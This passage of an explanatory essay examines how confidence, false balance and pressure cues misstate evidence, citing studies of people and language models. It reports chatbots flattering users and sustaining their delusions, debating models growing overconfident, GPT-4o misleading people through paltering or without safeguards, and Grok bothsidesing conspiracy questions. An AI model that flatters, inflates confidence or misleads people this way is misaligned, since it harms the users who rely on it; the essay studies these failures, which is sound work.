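The cheapest way to measure confidence in a transcript is to count words. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, scored each message like this:

confidence score = (certainty words − hedging words) / length of the message

One measure of expressed confidence subtracts the number of hedging words in a sentence from the number of certainty words, then divides by the total number of words. Certainty words include "clearly", "definitely" and "must", and hedging words include "might", "possibly" and "seems". "The leak might possibly come from upstairs" scores −2/7, or about −0.29, and "The leak definitely comes from upstairs" scores 1/6, or about 0.17.

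Researchers ran 7,500 simulated discussions in which two, three or five language models proposed and revised short labels for the themes of online comments. Every model's confidence score rose over the rounds. The researchers had picked comments on which human annotators disagreed a lot, so there was often no correct label, and the result can't show whether the increase in confidence was justified.

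Word lists also often misread sentences. A simple count would score both "I'm not definitely saying it's them" and "you must try the soup" as confident. It would give "It's the people upstairs" a zero, although that sentence expresses no doubt. The confidence scores for one model, DeepSeek, may have been too low because the researchers left its reasoning text in the messages, and such text is full of hedges.

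Even a correctly identified hedge doesn't correspond to one probability. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to read answers containing various expressions of confidence and give the lowest and highest probability that the AI system seemed to attach to each answer. The ranges averaged 23 percentage points in English and 29 in Hindi. Japanese speakers gave the most confident phrases lower probabilities than speakers of most other languages did.

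Asking a speaker for a probability gives readers a number they can use in calculations, so they don't have to translate the speaker's words into one. But the speaker may be bad at estimating probabilities or may have reasons to inflate them.

### How much evidence a rise requires

The rule for combining odds with a likelihood ratio also works backwards. Dividing someone's later odds by their earlier odds gives the likelihood ratio that would justify their change in confidence. Suppose Tom was 60% sure at first and is 90% sure by bedtime.

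- A probability of 60% is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.
- A probability of 90% is odds of 90 to 10, or 9.
- The required likelihood ratio is 9 / 1.5 = 6.

So during the evening Tom should have learned something six times more probable if the leak is upstairs than if it isn't. Perhaps the patch spread just after someone upstairs ran a bath. If that would happen 60% of the time with a leak upstairs and 10% of the time without one, it justifies the whole rise. Several weaker pieces of evidence could also justify it, provided that each adds something the others don't. A reader can therefore check which turns supplied the factor of 6.

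Increasing confidence by a similar amount takes stronger evidence near the top of the scale than near the middle. Going from 50% to 60% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, but going from 90% to 99% requires a ratio of 11.

Tom's own repetition of the claim has a likelihood ratio of about 1, since he would have repeated it whether or not it was true. The ratio for someone else's agreement depends on who is agreeing. If a chatbot agrees with 90% of its users' true suspicions and 80% of their false ones, its agreement has a ratio of 1.125, which would raise Tom's confidence from 60% to only about 63%. Suppose instead that a plumber, after looking at the ceiling, would blame the upstairs flat in 80% of the cases where it was responsible and 20% of those where it wasn't. The plumber's agreement would have a ratio of 4 and raise Tom's confidence from 60% to about 86%.

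The arithmetic is much less precise when the transcript contains only hedges. If "probably" could mean anything from 55% to 80% and "almost certainly" anything from 85% to 95%, moving from one to the other requires a likelihood ratio somewhere between 1.4 and 15.5. A reader can't fault a speaker for a rise like that without knowing more. It is still worth asking which turn supplied the evidence, because if none did, even a small rise has no support.

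### Two debaters who both expect to win

Telling whether confidence has risen too far usually requires judging the evidence. A debate avoids this, because the two sides' chances of winning must add up to 100%. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, used this to test ten language models, including OpenAI's o3-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They paired different models in 60 debates on six policy motions.

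1. Both models wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's.
2. Each read the opening speeches and wrote a rebuttal that had to quote the claims it answered.
3. Each read the rebuttals and wrote a final speech.

After every speech, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100 and explained its reasoning. Prasad and Nguyen then reran the debates with two copies of the same model, in three variations.

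| Opponents | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Copies, each able to see the other's number | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |
| Copies, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |

Two opponents can't both have a 75% chance of winning, yet in 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides reported at least 75%. This never happened when the models were told that their chance was 50%, but even then their average confidence crept up.

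Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. Since exactly one side wins each debate, the forecasts of well-calibrated debaters would average 50%, however the information was divided between them. Neither model had yet read the speech its opponent was writing, and that difference in information might explain conflicting forecasts in a single debate, but it can't explain the averages.

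The unseen speech may still account for some of the rise. When a model gave its second and third confidence ratings, it had just answered its opponent's points but had not yet seen the opponent's reply to its own. It should have allowed for that reply. Prompting models to consider why their opponent could win limited the rise to about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 6.7 points when they believed their opponent was highly skilled.

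The experiment can't show which individual models were too confident, because the AI judges often disagreed and gave the win to the side opposing the motion about 70% of the time. It is also unclear whether people would do better. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average, but this allows a comparison only of starting confidence, not of how much it rises.

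### What later work adds

The ten models date from early 2025 or before. Later experiments haven't repeated the policy debates. They have mostly used questions with known answers, so that researchers could compare confidence with accuracy.

In the debates about cause and effect in *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models became much more confident once they had settled on the same answer. A model that defended its answer against criticism became no less confident, and one that gave way often became more confident in its opponent's answer than it had been in its own. Some increase is reasonable when two models work out the same answer separately, because they are more likely to be right than one model alone, but a model that has just been persuaded by its opponent didn't reach the answer separately.

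Confidence can also rise when the answer gets worse. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, factual questions and then tried to talk it out of its answers with randomly chosen stock messages. They measured its confidence by the probabilities it assigned to its own words. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 10 to 20 percentage points, depending on the question set. In 23.7% of the conversations where the model became more confident, its answer had changed from right to wrong.

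In group discussions, the confidence that models report may be only weakly related to whether they are right. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that after three rounds of debate on a hard set of maths problems, one model's average confidence was about 98% and its accuracy about 14%. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models' average reported confidence before any debate was 99.5% when they were right and 97.2% when they were wrong, so it had hardly any room to rise.

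*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) tracked models' confidence from one round of discussion to the next. Confidence in the second round correlated at 0.69 with confidence in the first, but at only 0.10 with correctness. Answers given with 60% to 70% confidence were right slightly more often than those given with 90% or more.

Many of these models are small and open, so the figures may not apply to the strongest chatbots of late 2026. They still suggest that the problem persists in models newer than those in the original debates, and that a discussion between chatbots can add confidence without adding much information.

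### What hedges do to listeners

Dropping a hedge matters because listeners pay attention to hedges. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people in the UK recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and a chatbot picks it from 24 that the person can't see. The participants took the role of the person giving instructions and chose whether to accept each placement.

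The chatbot had picked the right piece only about 36% of the time. People who saw its original messages accepted 78% of the wrong placements and 79% of the right ones, so the messages did not help them tell the two apart. Others saw versions that described the chosen piece precisely, with or without an added expression of doubt. In one version, the researchers, who knew the answers, hedged only the wrong placements. In another, they added a hedge wherever the model was most uncertain.

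| Placement | Accepted with a description alone | Accepted in the version with hedges |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, hedged by researchers who knew the answer | 59% | 34% |
| Wrong, hedged because the model was uncertain | 57% | 41% |
| Right, hedged because the model was uncertain | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, left unhedged because the model was not uncertain enough | 56% | 62% |

Well-placed hedges cut acceptance of the wrong placements from 59% to 34%, while reducing acceptance of the right ones only slightly. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty gave no reliable benefit. Acceptance of the wrong placements fell from 57% to 41%, but the drop was not statistically significant, and people became much more suspicious of the right placements that carried a hedge (though there were only 13 of these).

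So people respond to a hedge whether or not it is warranted. This suggests that a speaker who drops a hedge removes a prompt for listeners to check the claim. The experiment doesn't test that directly, because it added hedges to single messages instead of removing them over a conversation. The participants were also judging recordings, and their choices had no consequences.

### Whether chatbots' hedges mean anything

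A chatbot that says "perhaps" at the start of a conversation and "probably" later may or may not have become more confident internally. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether such words reflect a model's internal confidence, using 13 models and 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's confidence in a sentence, they asked the model the same question many times and counted how often the new answers did not contradict that sentence. They then averaged these figures across all the sentences containing a given hedge.

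This allows a model to use hedges in its own way. If a model always said "perhaps" when it was 80% sure, a reader could learn what it meant. The models were fairly consistent within one type of task. For GPT-5, the typical error in predicting internal confidence from a hedge was 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it grew to 0.26 when the prediction was based on a different type of task. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12.

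Most models also seemed to rank their hedges consistently across tasks, but much of this consistency came from counting "no hedge" as one of the options. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. For models like these, a change from "perhaps" to "probably" is weak evidence of a change in internal confidence. Dropping the hedge altogether is probably more informative, but it still reflects how consistently the model would give the answer, not whether the answer is correct.

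Asking the chatbot for a percentage isn't a dependable remedy. In the multiple-choice tests by Terranova and colleagues, the percentages that models stated matched their accuracy least well. Their hedges matched it better, repeated sampling better still, and the probabilities that the models assigned to each option best. The order was different in the puzzle game, where the probabilities behind GPT-4.1's choices averaged 97% when only 53% were correct, while asking the model separately how likely each piece was gave an average of 55%.

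### Repeating a claim to people who reject it

Psychologists have known since 1977 that people are more likely to judge a statement true if they have encountered it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. Most of the evidence comes from trivia statements, which people have little reason to resist. In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) tested the effect on claims that their participants had reason to reject.

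People who accepted climate science spent eight seconds reading each of a series of statements, some of which fitted the views of climate sceptics. Fifteen minutes later they rated these and some new statements from 1 (definitely false) to 6 (definitely true). Seeing a sceptical claim once beforehand raised its average rating from 2.88 to 3.37 in the first experiment (47 people) and from 3.18 to 3.78 in the second (110 people). The scale's midpoint is 3.5, so people went from mild disbelief to roughly undecided.

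The effect also appeared among those most alarmed about climate change, whose ratings rose from 2.97 to 3.50. It held even for claims that people themselves labelled as sceptical, so it wasn't due to their missing the point of the claims.

Half of the sceptical claims in the first experiment were true, so believing them more wasn't always a mistake, but it was unjustified because reading a sentence twice is no evidence for it. The shift was about half a point on a six-point scale. Participants also read isolated statements rather than arguing with someone who kept repeating one. Jiang and colleagues note that for trivia the effect can last a month and grow over many repetitions, but nobody knows whether it also does so for claims people reject.

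### Long conversations with chatbots

The most extreme cases of claims growing more confident come from people who developed delusions while talking to chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on the logs of 19 users, which contain 391,562 messages. Many of the users had come to believe that the chatbot was sentient or that they had made a great scientific discovery. A language model labelled the messages, and its labels matched the majority view of human raters 77.9% of the time.

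More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning they affirmed or flattered the user or the user's ideas. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the conversation. They often rephrased what a user had just said, extended it, and added that it had enormous implications. The user then received a stronger version of their own idea that seemed to come from someone else.

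Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the same users' logs to estimate who was influencing whom. Their statistical model used the preceding messages to predict whether each message would endorse a delusion, and estimated how quickly each kind of influence faded.

- A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot, but the effect halved in about half a turn.
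- A chatbot's delusional message had a weaker effect on the user, which took 0.8 turns to halve.
- The chatbot's effect on its own later messages took 2.5 turns to halve. It was the largest influence on average over whole conversations, roughly tripling the odds of another delusional message.

This fits the idea that users introduce many of the claims and chatbots sustain them. A model that let chatbots influence users also fitted the logs much better than one that didn't. But one message can predict the next without causing it. If a conversation stays on whether a machine is sentient, the user and the chatbot may both keep endorsing the idea for reasons the model doesn't include. The labels also record only whether a message endorsed a delusion, not how confidently, so they are better evidence that false claims persist than that confidence rises.

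Most of these conversations took place with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock et al., 2026) tested how other models would respond by replaying 589 stretches of conversation from 18 users in the same collection and having each model write the next reply. The original chatbots had shown delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, in 86.2% of replies. The rate was 15.6% for GPT-5.4 and 64.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models weren't always better. GPT-4o had a higher rate (50.3%) than the older GPT-4 Turbo (32.3%).

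The researchers deliberately chose bad stretches of conversation, so any model could be expected to improve somewhat on the original replies. The effect of conversation length is more informative. Giving GPT-5.4 another 100 earlier messages raised its rate of delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points, even after allowing for how much of this behaviour the earlier replies contained. The test did not feed a model's replies back into the conversation, so it can't show whether a newer model would have let the delusion develop.

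All three studies draw on essentially the same few people, so they can't confirm one another as three separate samples would. Those people came forward, or were referred to the researchers by journalists and a support group, because they had been harmed. The logs therefore can't show how common such spirals are, or how likely a long conversation is to become one. The studies also had no comparison group of people who had long, harmless conversations. Without one, nobody can calculate a likelihood ratio for sycophancy as a sign of a spiral, since how often chatbots flatter other users is unknown and may be nearly as high.

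### When confidence should rise

Confidence often rises because someone has found something out. If Tom goes upstairs after supper and sees water on the bathroom floor, he has good reason to say "it's obviously them." Checking also counts as finding something out, even if it only confirms what he already thought, because the check could have come out the other way. Reasoning counts too, since a person who follows a proof to the end has good reason to be surer of the theorem, despite learning no new facts about the world.

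Other innocent explanations for an apparent rise in confidence are harder to see in a transcript. Tom may have got new evidence by phoning the neighbours between two recorded turns. Or his first "might" may have been politeness, in which case his confidence never rose.

The simplest way to tell these cases apart is to ask the speaker what has changed since they said "might". Someone who has learned something can usually name it, and the listener can then judge whether it supports a ratio of 6 or one closer to 1. Answers like "we've been through this" or "you agreed with me" suggest repetition or borrowed agreement. If the speaker cites someone else's agreement, the listener can ask whether that person examined new evidence or only heard the claim.

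Contrary evidence is another test. If Leila points out that the upstairs flat has been empty for a month, Tom should become less sure, at least until he has an explanation. If he stays just as certain, his confidence probably never depended on the evidence.

A pattern over many conversations is more revealing than a single rise in confidence. People can't reasonably expect the next thing they learn to make them more confident, because if they did, they should be more confident already. Over many topics, a careful speaker's confidence should therefore fall about as much as it rises. If Tom becomes surer of his first guess in every argument, something other than the evidence is probably the reason.

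## How false balance misstates the weight of evidence

False balance means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence or expert opinion clearly favours one. A speaker can use it to make a strong claim sound weak by treating a poorly supported objection as its equal. Each sentence may be accurate, and the speaker need not sound sure of anything, but a listener who takes the space each side gets as a guide to its support will be misled.

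### The gap between the real split and the one on show

Suppose 97 out of 100 experts accept a claim and 3 reject it, and a radio programme invites one from each camp. Listeners hear an even split, with half the airtime going to a view that 3% of the experts hold.

If the producer had picked two experts at random, their disagreement would be good evidence of an evenly split profession. Two experts from such a profession disagree half the time, while two from this one disagree only about 6% of the time, giving a likelihood ratio of more than 8 in favour of an even split. But the producer looked for one guest from each side, and could have found them in either profession. The ratio is therefore about 1, and the disagreement shows only that at least one dissenter exists. Listeners who don't know how the producer chose the guests can reason sensibly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

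In 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with a climate change denier. Read refused, and the station went ahead with another guest. The question was misleading because debating it takes for granted that the matter is still open. If listeners accept this assumption, the existence of a scientific controversy becomes part of the common ground, much as a presupposition does.

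False balance often takes one of these forms:

- "Some say the vaccine is safe, others say it isn't." "Some" could be 97 people and "others" could be 3.
- Symmetrical paragraphs, one beginning "Supporters argue" and the next, equally long, beginning "Critics argue".
- "The debate continues," which is true for as long as one person keeps arguing.
- Equal time for each side, with no mention of how many people hold each view.

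All of these also occur in fair accounts of open questions, so a reader has to know something about the evidence before treating them as markers of false balance. They are also weak evidence of motive. Quoting two opposing sides protects a journalist from accusations of bias and takes less time than finding out who is right, but it also helps someone who wants a settled question to look unsettled.

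### When equal treatment is fair

Giving two positions equal space is fair when they have roughly equal support. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, used real votes from a panel of economists at leading American universities.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
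| Letting taxi fares rise at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why typical US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Presenting one economist from each side would reflect the panel's views on the minimum wage fairly well, though it would omit the quarter who were uncertain. Doing the same for the carbon tax would badly misrepresent the panel's views. This format can also exaggerate how strongly the dissenters disagree. For example, one economist who voted against the statement on taxi fares commented, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose."

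That comment is partly about values, which economists can't settle by a vote. Whether a carbon tax cuts emissions cheaply is a factual question, but whether a country should have one also depends on how much hardship for drivers is acceptable. A speaker can give both sides of the second question and still answer the first plainly. *Confirming Our Biases?*, a 2026 study of language models, found that the models tended to avoid a direct yes or no on abortion and LGBT rights and to give more balanced replies. That may be appropriate where people disagree mainly about values.

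A count of experts is also only a stand-in for evidence. Experts who all rely on the same few studies are not independent, so 97% agreement doesn't make a claim 97% probable. A lone dissenter may have noticed something the others missed, and a speaker can choose whom to count as an expert. Still, someone who can't assess the evidence directly will usually do better with an honest count than with the impression left by two opposing guests.

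### How opposing comments affect readers

Koehler tested whether a comment from each side would mislead people even if they could see the full count. In three experiments, Americans saw how many critics had given each of ten unnamed films a positive, mixed or negative review, then estimated the film's overall score on a review website. Critics had widely praised five of the films and were lukewarm or divided about the rest. Some participants also read excerpts from the most positive and most negative reviews, labelled as such.

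People who read the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the praised films and the mediocre ones, with effects of 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. The largest effect came from the experiment in which participants had to rate each excerpt before scoring the film, which suggests that comments distort judgment more when people pay attention to them. In that experiment, people who had read the opposing excerpts gave the praised films 84.0 on average, compared with 88.9 from people who had seen only the count. Both groups gave the mediocre films about 54. However, only the first experiment found that the excerpts made people's estimates reliably less accurate.

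Koehler then gave 393 people the economists' votes on one of the four statements above. Some also read a comment from one economist on each side. Participants rated how much the panel agreed, estimated the chance that two randomly chosen members would share an opinion, and predicted how 20 more economists would vote.

The chance that two panel members agree depends only on their votes. For the carbon tax it is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02², or about 87%. Yet people who read the comments perceived less agreement, mainly on the two statements that most of the panel had accepted. They were also less likely to think that economists agreed enough on those issues to guide government policy. The effect on perceived agreement was small, explaining about 3% of the otherwise unexplained variation in people's answers, and it did not show up reliably in their predictions about 20 more economists.

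Han, Snook and Day (2024), in *Not every story has two sides*, found a similar pattern among 254 people who read about minimisation, an interrogation tactic that plays down the seriousness of a crime. Reading two opposing arguments made people think experts agreed less, especially when the researchers had presented agreement as high. It also reduced support for letting experts testify about the tactic.

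It is less clear why someone who can see that 93% of economists agree would be swayed by one who doesn't. Koehler suggests that people may fail to allow for how the comments were chosen. In an older experiment he cites, people who saw an interview with a sadistic prison guard drew conclusions about guards in general, even when they knew this one was unusually cruel. Opposing comments may also make people picture two camps and shift their estimates towards an even split, or the conflict may leave them unsure.

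Another possibility is dilution, in which useless information weakens the effect of useful information. Koehler considers this less likely because two typical reviews, which didn't conflict, did not blur people's judgments as two extreme ones did. This is weak evidence, though, because the results for typical reviews fell between those for extreme reviews and no reviews, and did not differ significantly from either.

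### Remedies and why they disagree

One remedy is to tell people where most experts stand. *When Fairness is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) tested this in three experiments on climate change. Reading a contrarian view made people perceive less agreement among experts, even when the consensus view appeared beside it, and whether or not the contrarian had any expertise. People who then read a statement about the weight of evidence showed no such drop, and some of their beliefs moved closer to the consensus than before. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (Kohl, Kim and colleagues, 2016) also found that describing how expert opinion is divided can remove some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create.

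Another approach is to invite guests in proportions closer to the real ones. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, mostly German students, a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease called dysomeria. The panel had either three advocates and three opponents of vaccination, or five advocates and one opponent. In all three experiments, watching the discussion made people less favourable to the vaccine. Outnumbering the opponents did not reliably help, even when every guest spoke. Results from the first experiment suggested that it might help if an advocate rebutted the opponent's claims, but the two larger experiments did not confirm this.

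In those two experiments, Schmid and colleagues also gave some participants a short explanation of false balance beforehand, without telling them that the discussion they were about to watch was falsely balanced. The warning reduced the damage to participants' intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine, but it protected their general attitude in only one of the experiments. Where it worked, the warning accounted for about 2% to 4% of the otherwise unexplained variation, compared with 6% to 15% for a rebuttal from an advocate.

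In *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?* (Han, Snook and Day, 2026), 307 people read a media report in which nearly 90% of experts agreed that body language and other non-verbal cues are unreliable signs of lying. Adding three comments from each side still lowered how much agreement people perceived among the experts, and warning people about the "fake debate" strategy had minimal effect.

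| Remedy | Study | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full count of experts | Koehler | Perceived agreement | Opposing comments still lowered it |
| Statement of consensus | Imundo and Rapp | Perceived agreement and own belief | No drop after the statement |
| Five guests against one | Schmid and colleagues | Opinions about a vaccine | No reliable benefit |
| Warning | Schmid and colleagues | Opinions about a vaccine | Small benefit |
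| Warning and a figure of nearly 90% | Han and colleagues (2026) | Perceived agreement and policy support | Minimal benefit from the warning |

Koehler's results on stating the consensus are compatible with Imundo and Rapp's because the two studies made different comparisons. Koehler gave everyone the count and tested whether comments still did harm. Imundo and Rapp tested whether a statement could make up for the harm. Suppose people guess that 70% of experts agree when they have no information, 55% after hearing two opposing guests, 90% after reading an accurate figure, and 80% after both. The figure more than offsets the effect of the guests, but people would still be better informed without the guests. Timing probably doesn't explain the difference. Imundo and Rapp put their statement after the contrarian view, but when Koehler varied whether the count came before or after the comments,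 perceived agreement did not change.

Outnumbering may have failed because it leaves viewers to work out what the numbers mean. About four in five participants could recall exactly how many advocates had taken part, so most had noticed the imbalance. They may not have taken it as evidence about experts in general, especially since all the advocates worked for the same agency. The larger group may also have made agreement seem greater without changing anyone's opinion of the vaccine. Schmid and colleagues measured only opinions, so their results can't rule this out.

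The conflicting results on warnings are harder to resolve. Readers in the 2026 study already had a figure for expert agreement, so a warning had less to add. They also tended to believe that body language gives liars away, whereas nobody had a prior opinion about dysomeria. The 2026 study had only about 60 people in each of its five groups, so it could have missed an effect as small as the one in the German experiments. On the other hand, some of the German students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly. For now, there is better evidence for stating plainly where experts stand than for warning people about false balance.

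### Chatbots that give both sides

A chatbot can create false balance in a single reply. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) asked seven chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024, posing as a casually curious user. They labelled a reply "bothsidesing" if it put conspiracy claims on an equal footing with information from authoritative sources. Two people who labelled the same replies agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

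The chatbots generally countered the theories with facts. Two versions of Grok-2 Mini, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, stood out for bothsidesing, although the standard version often countered with facts too. Asked whether Donald Trump had rigged the 2024 election, the other version, "Fun Mode", joked that there was "evidence of smoke" and that the truth remained elusive. Subtler cases depended on the order of information. ChatGPT 4 Mini began a reply about the assassination of John F. Kennedy with the theory that the CIA was involved, before naming Lee Harvey Oswald. It later added that there was no concrete evidence for the theory.

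The Kennedy assassination received more of this treatment than any other topic, and FitzGerald and colleagues think this is probably because some questions about it are still open. If so, some of those replies may have been fair. The labellers' close agreement shows that people can recognise a two-sided format, but it doesn't show that the format misstated the evidence in each case. The audit also didn't test how the replies affected readers, and companies have since replaced these models.

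Chatbots might present false balance when a user expresses doubt, since many of them tend to agree with their users. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, tested this with three small open models on climate change, vaccines and evolution. Cheon kept each question the same but varied the user's accompanying remarks from no particular view to strong scepticism. The measures included how often the replies used wording that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented two sides as comparable.

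None of the models resorted to false balance. On climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used almost three times as much consensus-asserting language with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. Qwen2.5 7B also asserted the consensus more, though in a softer tone, and Mistral 7B hardly changed. Word counts could miss false balance that comes from the structure of a reply, such as equal paragraphs for each side, but a language model that graded whole replies for false balance also gave scores near zero.

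The models were less steady in other ways. As the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five turns, Llama asserted established facts less firmly but rebutted myths more firmly. On vaccines, it rebutted myths slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical. Mistral may have seemed steady only because its internal activity barely reflected the user's doubt. When Cheon tried to tell from the models' internal activity whether a user was neutral or strongly sceptical, the best accuracy was 100% for Llama and Qwen but 72% for Mistral.

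These findings don't contradict the audit, which measured how often chatbots gave both sides, whereas Cheon measured whether doubt made them do it more. The two studies roughly agree on Cheon's question, because the chatbots in the audit countered conspiracy theories slightly more often when a question assumed the theory was true (78% of replies) than when it was neutral (73%).

### True facts from one side only

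A speaker can misstate the weight of evidence in the opposite direction by leaving one side out. Suppose a buyer wants to know whether a second-hand car is reliable, and ten facts are relevant. Two count in its favour, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, and eight count against it, each with a ratio of 1/2. If each fact adds something the others don't, the buyer can multiply the ratios. If the buyer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the car is reliable, their conclusion depends on which facts the seller mentions.

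| Facts the buyer hears | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the car is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1/64 | 1.5% |
| Two from each side | 1 | 50% |
| Only the two in its favour | 4 | 80% |

The seller tells no lies in any of these cases, but both false balance (giving two facts from each side) and one-sided selection (giving only the favourable facts) misstate the same evidence. A buyer who knows that the seller is choosing the facts should discount them. Almost any car has two good points, so hearing two from someone who wants to sell it is weak evidence that it is reliable. The buyer learns more by asking what is wrong with the car.

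In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested how far a chatbot can mislead people when it must make only accurate claims. They asked 818 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discuss it with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue truthfully either for or against it. When the chatbot argued for the theory, belief rose by an average of 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment that allowed the chatbot to lie, the rise was 11.9 points. About nine in ten of the theories were false.

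Costello and colleagues attribute much of the remaining effect to paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. The chatbot could pick out suggestive facts, omit context, or put two true claims side by side to imply a false one. A fact-checker who examines each claim separately would find little to object to.

Although the chatbot was told to be truthful, an AI fact-checker rated 5.9% of its claims for the theories as clearly false, a little under one per conversation. Those falsehoods probably don't explain the result, because belief rose by 5.1 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The instruction also worked partly by stopping the chatbot from arguing for the theory at all in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief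 fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

People may not notice that they are hearing only one side. In an experiment with 1,092 people, Costello and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards to argue for or against a theory by any means. Participants rated the model near the middle of a scale from unbiased to biased, whichever side it took. One of the warnings tested in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tells people that a chatbot may be "emphasizing one side of an issue".

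## Guilt, fear, urgency and other pressure cues

Pressure cues work on emotion, social standing or time. Unlike leaving out half the evidence, they don't have to mislead people about the facts. Experiments with chatbots have found only a weak and inconsistent link between the use of these cues and how many people change their minds, even though the cues are probably what most people picture when they think of manipulation.

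### Eight cues and their honest counterparts

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured eight cues from a longer catalogue by El-Sayed and colleagues. They chose the ones that experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics considered most threatening to people's ability to decide for themselves.

| Cue | What Carl might say | Honest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to guilt | "I sat with you in hospital for a week, and now you'd let me go under." | "You promised me the money in March, so I signed the lease." |
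| Appeal to fear | "Leave your money in the bank and you'll die poor." | "Your account pays 1% and prices are rising by 3%." |
| Othering and maligning | "The people telling you to wait are cowards who hate to see anyone succeed." | "My last partner took money from the till. I can show you the records." |
| Inducing doubt in one's environment | "Financial advisers and newspapers all lie about small businesses." | "That adviser earns commission on the fund she recommended." |
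| Inducing doubt in one's perception | "I never said it was risky. You always get confused about money." | "I think I said £5,000, not £500. Let's check the email." |
| False promise | "You'll double your money by Christmas, guaranteed." | "We made a profit last year, but you could lose everything you put in." |
| Social conformity pressure | "Everyone else has invested. Don't be the odd one out." | "Priya invested last year. Ask her how it's going." |
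| False urgency or scarcity | "I can only hold your share until tonight." (He could hold it for months.) | "The landlord wants an answer by Friday. Here's the letter." |

Guilt and social conformity give Nadia reasons to invest in the café whether or not the business is sound, because investing would relieve her guilt and let her fit in. Fear focuses her attention on escaping one danger, so she may not ask how likely it is or whether the café is any safer. Fear is also effective partly because people tend to give losses more weight than gains of the same size, a common bias that El-Sayed and colleagues mention. A false promise doesn't impair her reasoning, but it gives her a false figure to reason from.

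Other cues stop her from checking what Carl says. When he maligns people who advise caution, he gives her an excuse to ignore their arguments. If she stops trusting advisers and newspapers, she has fewer ways to find out whether he is right. If she stops trusting her own memory, she may not notice when he contradicts himself. A false deadline leaves her no time to check anything, which makes all the other cues more useful to him.

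El-Sayed and colleagues use the bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby's distinction between influence that bypasses reason by operating outside a person's awareness and influence that counters reason by stirring up emotions or desires the person is aware of. A guilt trip usually counters reason. Nadia may know exactly how Carl is making her feel, still think the café is a bad investment, and hand over the money anyway.

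El-Sayed and colleagues point out that good decisions take relevant emotions into account, and someone who feels no fear of a real danger is reasoning badly about it. Emotion becomes a problem when the facts don't justify it. The honest versions in the table aren't always calmer, but they give Nadia something she can check.

Whether a sentence contains a cue therefore depends partly on the facts, but only some of Akbulut and colleagues' definitions reflect this. An appeal to fear has to exaggerate or invent a danger, and maligning has to assign blame without enough justification. But their definition of an appeal to guilt covers any attempt to make people feel they have done wrong, and their definition of false urgency covers any pressure that emphasises a limited time. Someone who applied these two definitions literally would flag a fair reproach and a real deadline.

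### How Google DeepMind tested the cues

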